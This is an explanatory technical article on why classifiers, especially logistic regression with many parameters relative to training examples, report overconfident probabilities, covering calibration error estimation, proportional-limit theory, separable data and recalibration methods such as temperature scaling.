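# Why overparameterized models report miscalibrated confidence, and what theory predicts about it

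## What it means for a model's probability to be right

A probabilistic classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, and outputs a probability for each label the input might have. A hospital might send a patient home at 1% and order a biopsy at 10%, so it matters whether these probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. A classifier whose probabilities do match is called calibrated. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a system that assigns each of 1,000 patients a probability of 0.1 of having cancer. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them should have it. Many trained classifiers are not calibrated, and most often their probabilities are too close to 0 and 1.

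### From a score to a probability

The simplest classifier in wide use is logistic regression. It describes each input by d numbers, called features, and has one adjustable parameter, or weight, for each of them. To classify an input it multiplies every feature by its weight and adds up the results. The sum is the logit, z, and the sigmoid function turns it into a probability:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

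With two classes, the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 means even odds, or a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 2.2 means odds of 9 to 1, or a probability of 0.9. Doubling every weight raises that second logit to 4.4, the odds to 81 to 1 and the probability to 0.99, with the same input and the same predicted label. The predicted label therefore depends only on the direction of the weight vector (the list of all d weights), and increasing the vector's length makes the probabilities more extreme. Neural network classifiers also end in logits, but their earlier layers compute the features.

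Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce the log loss, which for a single example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true label. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11 when that label is correct and 2.30 when it is wrong. If the label is correct 70% of the time, the average loss is 0.61 for a reported probability of 0.7, 0.69 for 0.5 and 0.76 for 0.9. The average loss is lowest when the model reports the true probability, and any loss with this property is called a proper loss.

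Training a model on log loss does not guarantee that it will report true probabilities. True probabilities minimise the expected loss over every case that could come up, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of examples, and the weights that do best on those examples may not do best on new ones.

### Calibration, and how it differs from accuracy

A classifier is calibrated if, for every p, a fraction p of the inputs that receive probability p turn out to have the label. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) gives the example of ten forecasts at 0.7, which are perfectly calibrated if seven come true. A single forecast at 0.7 misses by 0.3 if the event happens and by 0.7 if it does not, so calibration only makes sense for a group of forecasts.

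The calibration gap at level p is p minus the true frequency of the event among the cases given probability p. If events forecast at 0.7 happen half the time in the long run, the gap is 0.7 − 0.5 = 0.2. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, use the sign of the gap to define the direction of the error. When p is above one half, a positive gap means the model is overconfident and a negative gap means it is underconfident. The signs are reversed when p is below one half. For example, if it rains on 20% of the days when a forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.1, the gap is −0.1. The forecaster is overconfident about dry weather, which gets a probability of 0.9 but happens on only 80% of those days.

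A classifier can be calibrated without being useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is calibrated, but the forecast doesn't help distinguish rainy days from dry ones. Log loss is lower for a calibrated classifier that separates the classes better. Take a set of pictures, half of dogs and half of cats. A classifier that gives every picture a 0.5 probability of being a dog has a log loss of 0.69. Another that outputs 0.8 for some pictures and 0.2 for the rest, and is correct about both frequencies, has a log loss of 0.50. Both have a calibration gap of zero everywhere, but they differ in refinement error, the loss that remains after the best possible remapping of a model's probabilities. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that any proper loss splits exactly into a calibration part and a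 refinement part. A model can also be accurate but miscalibrated, as when it is right 95% of the time but outputs 0.999 every time.

The calibration part is easier to repair, because it only requires changing the probabilities assigned to the model's existing scores. Temperature scaling divides every logit of a trained model by one number, the temperature, chosen to minimise log loss on held-out data (examples not used in training). Platt scaling replaces each logit z with az + b, fitting the slope a and offset b in the same way. A temperature of 2 would exactly undo the doubled weights in the example above.

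### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most models output probabilities on a continuous scale, so hardly any two inputs receive the same one, and we can't measure how often predictions with a probability of exactly 0.7317 are correct. Researchers usually group predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability of the predicted label. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its fraction of correct predictions on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) warn in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

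Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the picture into one number, the average size of the calibration gap over all predictions. The binned estimate of it is

ECE ≈ Σ (n_b / n) × |confidence_b − accuracy_b|

where n is the number of predictions, n_b is the number in bin b, and the other two terms are averages within that bin. Here is a made-up test set of 100 predictions in three bins.

| Confidence range | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
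|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.67 | 20 | 0.60 | 13 | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| 0.67 to 0.83 | 30 | 0.75 | 21 | 0.70 | +0.05 |
| 0.83 to 1.00 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | +0.11 |

The estimated ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.08, so the model's confidence is off by eight percentage points on average. The formula ignores whether confidence is above or below accuracy, so an underconfident model could have the same ECE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore adds a measure from psychology, average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here that is 0.82 − 0.76 = 0.06, which means the model is overconfident on average.

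### Why the binned estimate is unreliable

The gap of −0.05 in the first row of the table comes from 13 correct predictions where a calibrated model would average 12. If one of those 13 pictures had a different label, the gap would be gone. The ECE adds the absolute values of the gaps, so chance differences like this one do not cancel, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive score on a finite test set.

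A perfectly calibrated model can have a large estimated calibration error when the test set is small. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated such a model, with confidences that followed those of a real image classifier, and scored it on 200 examples with 15 bins. Over a million repetitions, the estimate was systematically and substantially above zero. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) gives a formula for the squared version of the binned error when a perfectly calibrated model's forecasts spread evenly between 0 and 1. With K bins and n forecasts, the expected value is close to K/(6n). For 15 bins and 200 forecasts that is 0.0125, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 0.11 between confidence and accuracy, although the true gap is zero. With 20,000 forecasts the typical gap drops to about 0.01. This spurious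 error also differs between models because it depends on how the test cases fall across the bins, as *Mixed neural posterior estimation for simulators with discrete and continuous parameters* (2026) explains.

Wider bins hold more cases and so reduce the noise, but they can make the estimated error too low. Merging the three rows of the table into one lowers the ECE from 0.08 to 0.06, because the underconfidence in the first row then offsets part of the overconfidence in the others. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can hide calibration error but never add to it. They also constructed cases in which the binned error is zero while the true error is at least 0.49. When they tested a recalibrated image classifier, they measured an error of about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that.

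The right number of bins depends on the pattern of the errors, which nobody knows beforehand. Kipnis (2026), in *Why Constants Matter in Distribution Testing*, gives an example for forecasts of continuous quantities, where the same trade-off arises. The miscalibration there is a wave with 50 cycles across the probability scale, and its true size is 0.127. Fifty equal bins would show no miscalibration, because each holds one full cycle. With 5,000 test cases, using more than 303 bins leaves so few cases in each bin that even the best test cannot keep its combined rate of false alarms and misses under 10%. The problem is worse with small data sets. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew reliability diagrams of one season's daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins, and got three drastically different pictures.

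Better estimators exist. Roelofs and colleagues found less bias when each bin holds the same number of examples. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) uses no bins, and its estimate is, on average, no higher than the true error. But most studies still report binned ECE, and a difference of a point or two in that measure, on a few hundred test cases, is weak evidence that one model is better calibrated than another.

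### Overparameterized models and the proportional limit

A model is overparameterized if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples, so that training can usually fit the labels exactly, including the wrong ones. *A Farewell to the Bias-Variance Tradeoff?* (Dar, Muthukumar and Baraniuk, 2021) uses a similar definition, but *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) lists several others and finds no agreed one. The natural measure is κ = d/n, the ratio of parameters to training examples. A logistic regression with 800 features and 4,000 examples has κ = 0.2, and a network with 10 million parameters and 50,000 training images has κ = 200. Language models fit this description less well. Dar and colleagues leave large-scale pretraining out of their standard cases because it often passes over the text only once or a few times and need not bring the training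 loss near zero.

Textbook statistics keeps d fixed and lets n grow without bound, so κ shrinks to zero. In that limit, the fitted weights of a logistic regression are nearly unbiased. The calibration gap shrinks like 1/√n, and Bai and colleagues note that it is about as likely to be positive as negative. Miscalibration is then due to chance, so there is no systematic error for a theory to explain.

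Practitioners have long trusted these results whenever they had five or ten examples per parameter. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, tested a case with 4,000 examples and 800 features, or five examples per feature. The fitted weights were about one and a half times as large as the true ones. Scaling up to 40,000 examples and 8,000 features would not have helped, because the ratio of features to examples, κ, would stay the same.

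The proportional limit captures this situation by letting d and n grow without bound while their ratio κ stays fixed. The calibration gap at each level p then converges to a definite value, whose sign can be derived. The two limits disagree because the gap has, roughly, a random part of order 1/√n and a systematic part of order d/n. With 10,000 examples and 5 parameters, these are 0.01 and 0.0005, up to constants, so the random part dominates. With 2,000 parameters, the random part is still 0.01 but the systematic part is 0.2. Modern models are much closer to the second case.

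### Is size to blame?

The common explanation of overconfidence is that large networks memorise their training data. A network large enough to fit every training label can keep lowering its training loss just by scaling up its weights, which pushes the probability of each label it already gets right closer to 1. It then assigns the same extreme probabilities to new inputs, where it is less accurate. Guo and colleagues proposed a version of this in 2017, when they found that the image networks of the time were overconfident, and Lane still calls it the usual explanation in a review.

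It is plausible that a network's size causes miscalibration, but this is hard to test on real networks. Larger networks usually differ from smaller ones in accuracy too. Nobody knows the true probability that a given photograph shows a cat, so researchers have to estimate the calibration gap by grouping predictions into bins. Guo and colleagues said they could not claim causality.

A mathematical model avoids these difficulties because the theorist picks the true weights and draws the labels from them. The theorist therefore knows the true probability for every input exactly, and can vary κ while holding everything else fixed. Bai and colleagues proved that ordinary logistic regression is overconfident even when it has far too few parameters to memorise its training set, so memorisation cannot be the whole explanation for overconfidence.

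## Logistic regression with plenty of data

Bai and colleagues study logistic regression on labels generated by a true logistic model, so the classifier has the right form. There are several training examples for every weight, and training minimizes log loss on those examples with no penalty on large weights. The length of the learned weight vector and its angle to the true weight vector determine how overconfident the classifier becomes.

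### A true model and a learned one

Each input x has d features drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. Its true logit is w*·x, where w* is a fixed vector of true weights, and its label is 1 with probability σ(w*·x).

The length of w* is the signal strength, γ. With these inputs, the true logit is also normally distributed, with standard deviation γ. When γ = 1, about two-thirds of inputs have a true probability between 0.27 and 0.73, so the labels are quite random. When γ = √5 (about 2.24), the range for the same share of inputs widens to between 0.10 and 0.90.

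Training on n labelled examples produces the learned weights, ŵ, and the classifier reports σ(ŵ·x) for a new input x. With unlimited data, ŵ would equal w*, and the classifier would be perfectly calibrated.

### Deriving the calibration gap

If the classifier reports probability p for a new input, the learned logit is z = ln(p/(1 − p)). To find the calibration gap, we need the average true probability over all inputs for which the classifier reports p.

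The report determines only how far the input extends in the direction of ŵ. This distance is z/R, where R is the length of ŵ. The parts of the input perpendicular to ŵ don't affect the report, so they remain as random as before.

Now split the true weight vector in the same way. Let c be the alignment, the cosine of the angle between ŵ and w*. The part of w* along ŵ has length γc, and the part at right angles has length γ√(1 − c²). The true logit of an input that received the report p is therefore

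true logit = (γc/R) · z + γ√(1 − c²) · Z

where Z is a standard normal random number. Turning this logit into a probability and averaging over Z gives the true frequency, so

gap(p) = p − E[ σ( (γc/R) · z + γ√(1 − c²) · Z ) ]

where E denotes the average over Z. The formula is exact for any learned weights, however training found them, as long as the inputs are Gaussian.

One source of error in this formula is that ŵ can be too long. If ŵ points in the same direction as w* but is twice as long, then c = 1 and the true logit is half the learned one. Predictions made with 90% confidence are then correct 75% of the time.

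The other source of overconfidence is error in the direction of the learned weight vector. When c is below 1, the true logit is smaller on average than the learned one, and it also varies among inputs with the same reported confidence. This variation lowers the average probability further because the sigmoid flattens as the logit grows. For example, a logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.88, but an even mixture of logits 1 and 3 gives an average of only 0.84. A misaligned weight vector therefore has to be shorter than the true one to be calibrated, but training without a penalty makes it longer.

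### Why the learned weights are too long

Suppose training recovered each of the d true weights plus a small random error. Each error alone would hardly matter, but together they form a vector that, in high dimensions, is almost at right angles to w*. Adding this vector to w* turns it away from the true direction and, by Pythagoras' theorem, makes it longer.

The theory of Sur and Candès gives the size of this effect in the proportional limit, and adds a systematic one. On average, each learned weight is α times the true weight, with α above 1. Around that average there is random error with variance s²/n. The squared errors of d weights add up to κs², which gives

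R² = α²γ² + κs² and c = αγ/R

With d fixed and n growing, κs² goes to zero and α to 1, which is why textbook theory predicts no systematic gap.

Sur and Candès obtain α and s from three equations with three unknowns. The remaining unknown measures how strongly a training example pulls its own fitted logit towards its own label. In words, the equations fix the following:

- The random error in the weights must match the noise that the training residuals (label minus fitted probability) feed into them.
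- The residuals must have no remaining correlation with the true logits, since otherwise training could still lower the loss by rescaling the part of ŵ along w*.
- The pulls of all the examples on their own fitted logits must add up to d, one for each weight.

The equations come from an algorithm called approximate message passing, which updates the weights in rounds. If the weights stop changing, they minimise the log loss. A few numbers describe the average behaviour of the algorithm's errors in each round, and when these numbers stop changing, they solve the three equations. The solution depends only on κ and the signal strength, so predicting the inflation doesn't require knowing the individual true weights.

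For κ = 0.2 and signal strength √5, the solution is α = 1.499 and s = 4.744, whereas the textbook formula gives α = 1 and s = 2.66. The predicted α matches the inflation that Sur and Candès observed at this ratio. At κ = 0.1, the predicted inflation is 1.1678, and the average over 68,000 simulated data sets was 1.1703 with 200 features and 1.1681 with 800. Sur and Candès also replaced the Gaussian features with ones that take the values 0, 1 and 2, as genetic variants do, and the predicted inflation of 1.499 still matched the results.

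### The theorem

Bai and colleagues substituted the limiting length and alignment into the formula for the gap and proved two statements about it, both in the proportional limit at a fixed signal strength.

1. There is some κ₀ > 0, depending only on the signal strength, such that for every κ up to κ₀ and every p between 0.5 and 1, the calibration gap converges to a positive number.
2. For small κ this number is C_p · κ, where C_p is positive and does not depend on κ, plus an error that shrinks faster than κ.

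Logistic regression is overconfident at every confidence level, and halving κ, the ratio of parameters to examples, roughly halves the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap over all predictions, or ECE, is also proportional to κ. An earlier general bound guaranteed only that the ECE was at most of order √κ, and did not establish whether the model was overconfident or underconfident.

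The theorem does not give a value for κ₀, so the proof covers only "small enough" κ. The difficulty is that the three equations have no closed-form solution. Bai and colleagues approximate the solution near κ = 0, where α is close to 1 + Aκ and s² is close to a constant S. The leading part of the gap is then

gap(p) ≈ κ · [ σ′(z) · z · (A + S/γ²) − ½ σ″(z) · S ]

Here σ′ is the slope of the sigmoid and σ″ is its curvature. They prove that A + S/γ² is always positive, so the first term is positive for every p above one half. The sigmoid is concave for positive logits, so σ″ is negative and the second term is positive too.

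### A worked example

A logistic regression with 1,000 examples and 100 features has κ = 0.1, which meets the old rule of thumb of ten examples per parameter. For a first estimate at a signal strength of 1, we can ignore the inflation by setting α = 1 and use the small-κ value for the random error.

1. For logistic regression, S is 1 divided by the average slope of the sigmoid over all true logits. With signal strength 1 the average slope is 0.2066, so S = 4.84.
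2. The squared length is R² = 1 + 0.1 × 4.84 = 1.484, so R = 1.218.
3. The alignment is c = 1/1.218 = 0.821, which corresponds to an angle of about 35 degrees.
4. A reported probability of 0.9 means a learned logit of ln 9 = 2.197. The multiplier is c/R = 0.674, so the true logit is centred on 0.674 × 2.197 = 1.481.
5. The scatter around that centre has standard deviation √(1 − 0.821²) = 0.571.
6. Without the scatter the true probability would be σ(1.481) = 0.815. Averaging over the scatter lowers it to 0.800.

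Predictions made with 90% confidence are therefore correct about 80% of the time. The excess length and the error in direction contribute about equally to this overconfidence. If only the length were wrong, these predictions would be correct 86% of the time, and if only the direction were wrong, about 84.5%.

But this estimate understates the classifier's overconfidence. Solving the three equations in full gives an inflation of about 1.12 and raises s² from 4.84 to about 7. The squared length becomes 1.95 and the alignment 0.80, and predictions made with 90% confidence are correct only 76 or 77% of the time. The leading-order formula for the gap, which includes the inflation, gives a consistent result. With A = 1.05, the gap at this confidence level is 1.34κ, or 13 percentage points.

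The same calculation works with the constants that Sur and Candès report for the stronger signal.

| κ | Signal strength | Inflation α | Learned length / true length | Alignment | A reported 90% is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.12 | 1.40 | 0.80 | 76–77% of the time |
| 0.1 | 2.24 | 1.17 | 1.26 | 0.93 | 80–81% |
| 0.2 | 2.24 | 1.50 | 1.77 | 0.84 | 69% |

The classifier also reports high confidence too often. In the first row, only about 3% of inputs have a true probability of at least 0.9 for either label, but the classifier reports a probability that high for about 12%. Someone who acted without review on every prediction of at least 0.9 would act on about four times as many cases as the true probabilities justify.

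### Simulations and a test on images

The theorem assumes infinite data and small κ, so it may not describe real data sets. Bai and colleagues simulated logistic regression with 100 features, signal strength 1, and 10,000, 2,000, 1,000 or 400 examples, which puts κ between 0.01 and 0.25. They trained five classifiers at each size and calculated each one's gap exactly from the formula, without a test set or bins. The classifiers were overconfident at every κ tested, and the gap grew with κ. The average simulated curve was almost identical to the predicted one, even with 100 features.

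Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, calculated the gap for larger κ in a closely related model. They found overconfidence there too, up to the separation threshold, which is near κ = 0.42 in their example. In another example, with κ = 0.1, the classifier was overconfident even though its error rate was 17.4%, close to the best possible rate of 17.3% with the same data. Near-optimal accuracy is therefore not evidence that the probabilities are right.

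Photographs are a harder test because their pixels are not independent Gaussian numbers and no linear model generated their labels. Bai and colleagues used the first five classes of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled images, with 25,000 images for training and 5,000 for testing. Each image has 3,072 features, so the five-class classifier has 15,360 weights, or about 0.6 per training image. The final training loss was well above zero, so the classifier had not memorised the labels.

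The linear classifier was overconfident on the real labels, especially at high confidence. This could have been because a linear model is wrong for photographs, so a second classifier was trained on the same images with new labels, drawn at random using the first classifier's predicted probabilities. A linear model was correct for these labels by construction, yet the overconfidence was worse. Repeating the experiment with all ten classes also produced overconfidence on both the real and the generated labels. The wrong form of model is therefore not needed to explain overconfidence on these images, although a single data set can't show how general this is.

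When the model has the wrong form, the gap may not vanish even with very plentiful data. Clarté and colleagues generated labels with a probit link (the cumulative curve of the normal distribution) and fitted a logistic model to them. As κ went to zero, the gap at p = 0.75 levelled off at a tiny value, near 0.0011. They expect some mismatch of this kind in most real data, so the gap should eventually stop shrinking in proportion to κ.

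### The role of the link function

The link function turns a logit into a probability, and in logistic regression it is the sigmoid. Bai and colleagues asked whether overconfidence depends on this choice. They let the labels follow a different smooth, increasing and symmetric link and trained with the matching loss, so that unlimited data would still recover the true weights.

The leading-order formula still holds when the new link replaces σ, and the sign of the gap now depends on the link's curvature. If the link is concave or straight at the logit that corresponds to p, the classifier is overconfident at that p for all small enough κ. A link that is concave for all positive logits, like the sigmoid or the probit, therefore makes the classifier overconfident at every p above one half.

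For small κ, underconfidence at a given p requires a link that is convex at the corresponding logit, meaning that its slope is still increasing there. Scatter in the true logit then raises the average probability instead of lowering it. Bai and colleagues show that two conditions together are enough:

- The average of z · σ″(z) over the true logits is positive. To leading order, this means that training shrinks the weights instead of inflating them.
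- At the logit in question, σ″(z) is greater than 2zσ′(z)/γ², so that the effect of the curvature outweighs the effect of the excess length.

They then constructed a link that meets both conditions at signal strength 1:

σ(z) = ½ + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π

Below that range it is 0 and above it is 1. The proof uses a slightly smoothed version. The link is convex for logits between 0 and π, or probabilities from 0.5 to 0.75, but the conditions for underconfidence are guaranteed only up to a logit of 0.96, which corresponds to a probability of 0.511. In the simulations, too, underconfidence appeared only between about 0.50 and 0.51, and Bai and colleagues call the effect weak. The example is also unusual because the link is so flat near zero that two-thirds of all inputs have a true probability within about 0.011 of one half, which makes most labels nearly random.

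No link can produce underconfidence at every level. A probability cannot exceed 1, so an increasing link must flatten, and therefore be concave, somewhere above one half. The example proves that a correctly specified classifier need not be overconfident, but it gives little reason to expect underconfidence from the links that people use.

### Correcting the probabilities

The overconfidence in this model is easy to correct. The average true probability depends only on the reported one, so any method that learns the relation between the two can remove the gap. Averaging a sigmoid over Gaussian scatter gives very nearly another sigmoid with a smaller logit, so dividing every logit by a single number, the temperature, removes almost all of the error. In the worked example, the right temperature is about 1.9.

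Correcting the inflation of the weights makes them unbiased but does not calibrate the predicted probabilities. Sur and Candès estimate α from the data and divide every learned weight by it, which centres the predictions on the true probabilities. But the random errors in the weights remain, and they still make the weight vector too long and turn it away from the true direction. With κ = 0.2 and signal strength √5, a prediction of 90% is correct only about 78% of the time after this correction, compared with 69% without it.

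Li and Sur (2025), in *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification*, use the gap formula to correct the model's confidence. They estimate the angle between the learned and true weights, mainly from the training data, and report the average probability the formula gives. They prove that these probabilities are calibrated in the proportional limit, and that no other remapping of the same logits comes closer to the true probabilities. They also prove that Platt scaling converges to the same probabilities as the held-out set grows, exactly for a probit link and approximately for the sigmoid.

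Li and Sur also tested their correction on features from real data sets, using simulated labels and fitting the weights with a mild penalty. On crime statistics for US communities, with 200 examples and 100 features, the correction reduced the ECE from 0.17 to 0.03. Platt scaling reached 0.06 with 100 held-out examples and 0.03 with 500. However, their estimate of the angle was unstable on real features, so they supplied the true angle, which is unknown in practice. Until the angle can be estimated reliably on real features, held-out examples are the safer choice.

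Medical statisticians have long dealt with the same error, which they measure by the calibration slope, the factor by which a model's logits should be multiplied to fit new patients. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and in the worked example it would be about 0.54. *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models* (2025) treats a slope close to 1 as a key aim when choosing how many patients a study needs. It also warns against relying on a shrinkage factor to correct the weights when data is scarce. Shrinking the weights improves the slope on average, but the shrinkage factor is an uncertain estimate, so the slope varies more from one study to the next. A particular hospital's model may be no more likely to be acceptably calibrated than without the correction.

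Newer work tries to get the correction from a single fit. *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* (2026) uses the fitted probabilities to estimate one common factor for the scores, without resampling the data or estimating how the features are correlated. Its theory also assumes Gaussian features and no penalty.

### How far parameter count is to blame

Models can be overconfident without being overparameterized. Bai and colleagues simulated classifiers with between 4 and 100 training examples per weight, and the classifiers were still overconfident. Overconfidence in a large network therefore does not prove that the network has memorised its training data.

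The number of parameters still matters a great deal, because the gap grows with κ. With signal strength 1, a reported confidence of 90% is off by about 1 percentage point at κ = 0.01 and by about 13 at κ = 0.1. In this model, having too many parameters for the available data does cause overconfidence, even when there are far fewer parameters than examples.

Calibration also depends on how the classifier uses its data. Clarté and colleagues compared logistic regression with a Bayesian classifier, which averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors, giving more weight to those that fit the data better. With the same data and number of features, the Bayesian classifier had a calibration gap of exactly zero at every p, although, unlike logistic regression, it must be given the noise level of the labels. The comparison shows that a high κ causes overconfidence only when the method uses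 a single best-fitting weight vector and doesn't account for the uncertainty about it.

These results give no numerical prediction for a modern network with κ = 200. The leading-order formula applies near κ = 0, and the three equations have no solution beyond the separation threshold, where no finite weights minimise the log loss. *Finite Sample Rates for Logistic Regression with Small Noise or Few Samples* points out that a finite data set may be separable even when the limiting theory rules this out.

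Logistic regression also has one weight per input feature. Raising κ by adding features therefore increases both the number of parameters and the dimension of the data, so the two effects can't be separated in this model.

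## Logistic regression when the training data can be perfectly separated

With enough features, some linear rule fits every training label, including labels that are wrong by chance. Statisticians call such data separable. Log loss then has no minimum, so training never converges to a finite weight vector, and the classifier's overconfidence depends on when training stops.

### Why log loss has no minimum

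When the training data can be perfectly separated, some weight vector classifies every example correctly. An example's margin is its logit, with the sign set so that the margin is positive when the logit favours the correct label. With these weights every margin is positive, and doubling the weights doubles every margin. An example adds 0.31 to the loss at margin 1, 0.13 at margin 2, 0.018 at margin 4 and 0.0003 at margin 8. Repeatedly doubling the weights therefore moves the total loss towards zero, but no finite weights reach it.

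If the data are not separable, every direction of the weight vector leaves at least one example on the wrong side. An example with margin −1 has a loss of 1.31, and doubling the weights three times raises its loss to 8. As the weights grow, this increase eventually exceeds the decrease in loss on the other examples, so the total loss is lowest at a finite weight length.

### The separation threshold

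Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, calculated when training data with Gaussian features can be perfectly separated. In the limit where the numbers of features and training examples grow with a fixed ratio κ, the probability that the data are separable jumps from 0 to 1 as κ crosses a single value, the separation threshold.

When the labels are pure noise, the threshold is κ = 1/2, which Thomas Cover derived decades earlier by counting. The probability that some linear rule fits n coin-flip labels with d features equals the probability of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 1,000 examples, this probability is under 0.1% for 450 features, 50% for 500 and over 99.9% for 550.

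The threshold is lower when the labels depend on the features. For balanced classes it is

κ = min over t of E[ max(0, Z − tV)² ]

Here V is how far an example lies along the true direction, with its sign reversed if the label is negative, and Z is a standard normal random number. Giving the true direction weight t adds tV to each example's margin. The formula measures the average squared shortfall that the other features have to make up. Without a signal, V is as often negative as positive, so the best t is 0 and the average squared shortfall is half the average of Z², or 1/2. With a signal, the true direction puts most examples on the correct side, so fewer other features are needed to fit the rest. The threshold is about 0.44 at signal strength 1 and 0.345 at signal strength 2, and it falls towards zero as the signal grows.

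Candès and Sur checked the theory on simulated data sets of 4,000 examples, and the data became separable where the formula predicts. Unequal classes also lower the threshold, to κ = 0.255 when 90% of the labels belong to one class and the features carry no information. In the simulations, the data sets were never separable below κ = 0.24 and always separable above 0.28.

### Where gradient descent goes

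Gradient descent repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the training loss fastest. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that, on separable data, the length of the weight vector grows without bound while its direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

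Each example affects the weight update in proportion to the probability the model still gives to the wrong label, which is roughly e^(−margin) once the margin is large. An example with margin 5 therefore has about 150 times as much effect as one with margin 10. As the weights grow, the examples nearest the boundary dominate the updates and determine the final direction of the weights.

The gradient shrinks as the weight vector grows, so the vector's length increases only logarithmically with the number of training steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it. The training loss falls much faster, in proportion to 1 over the number of steps, so it can be tiny long before the vector's direction has settled.

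The limit depends on the algorithm, but not on the starting point or, if it is small enough, the step size. In one experiment, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, reached a different rule.

Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10 images. Between 50 and 4,000 passes over the training data, the length of its last layer's weights grew from 13.6 to 27.5. The network labeled held-out images more accurately, with its error rate falling from 12.4% to 8.9%, but its probabilities got worse, with log loss on those images rising from 0.52 to 1.18. The loss on each misclassified held-out example grows with the length of the weights, and a few of these losses can outweigh the gain from correcting other examples.

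Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the held-out error rate, not the loss, to decide when to stop training. This is good advice for someone who needs only the labels, but the resulting model would be badly overconfident, so anyone acting on its probabilities would need to recalibrate it first.

### A worked example

Suppose the signal strength is 2 and the learned direction has an alignment of 0.7 with the true one, an angle of about 46 degrees. For an input one standard deviation along the learned direction, the gap formula from the previous section gives an average true logit of 2 × 0.7 = 1.4, with a scatter of 2 × √(1 − 0.7²) = 1.43 around it. Averaging the sigmoid over that scatter gives a true probability of about 0.74.

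The classifier's logit for this input equals the length of its weight vector. The table shows what happens as that length grows and the direction stays fixed.

| Weight length | Reported probability for this input | Average confidence, all inputs | Accuracy | Average log loss on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.89 | 0.68 | 1.06 |
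| 20 | nearly 1 | 0.97 | 0.68 | 3.77 |

Changing the length of the weight vector doesn't change the classifications, so the accuracy stays at 68%. At length 1, the classifier is almost perfectly calibrated. At length 2, the length of the true weight vector, it is already overconfident at this alignment. At length 5, its log loss is worse than the 0.69 that a classifier would get by predicting a probability of 50% every time.

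Dividing the logits in the last row by a temperature of about 20 would recover the classifier in the first row. That temperature has to be chosen using held-out data, because a lower temperature always fits the training data better.

Clarté and colleagues found that the calibration gap at level p tends to p − 0.5 as the length of the weight vector goes to infinity. This is because nearly all inputs then receive a probability close to 0 or 1. Only inputs almost exactly on the boundary still receive a moderate probability such as 0.75, and their labels are about equally likely to be either class.

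### Stopping early

If the weights pass through a reasonable length on their way to infinity, training could stop there. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that stopping early can work. The proof assumes that the labels come from a true logistic model, as in the previous section, but that the features have unequal variances with a finite total, so most features barely vary.

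In the simplest version of the result, training stops as soon as its loss falls to the loss that the true weights would have on the same data. The proof has three main steps:

1. Gradient descent starts at zero. Until the stopping time, its distance from the true weights is never more than it was at the start, so the learned vector is at most about twice as long as the true one.
2. For weights of limited length, the training loss is close to the expected loss on new data when there are many examples.
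3. The expected loss is therefore close to that of the true weights, which is the lowest possible. Log loss is a proper loss, so the reported probabilities must be close to the true ones.

As the number of training examples grows, the early-stopped classifier's predicted probabilities approach the true ones, even if the classifier has more parameters than examples. Training to convergence on separable data instead makes the expected log loss infinite and leaves the predicted probabilities a fixed distance from the true ones.

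Wu and colleagues illustrated this with 2,000 features and 1,000 examples, so κ = 2. The variance of the i-th feature was 1/i², and only the first 100 features affected the labels. When training stopped at a suitable time, the log loss and the error rate on new data were both close to their best possible values. Both rose as training continued and began to fit every label. The first feature alone accounts for about 61% of the total variance, so the problem is much easier than one would expect from its number of parameters. If all features have equal variance, the bound on the excess loss is of order κ, up to logarithmic factors, and does not shrink in the proportional limit.

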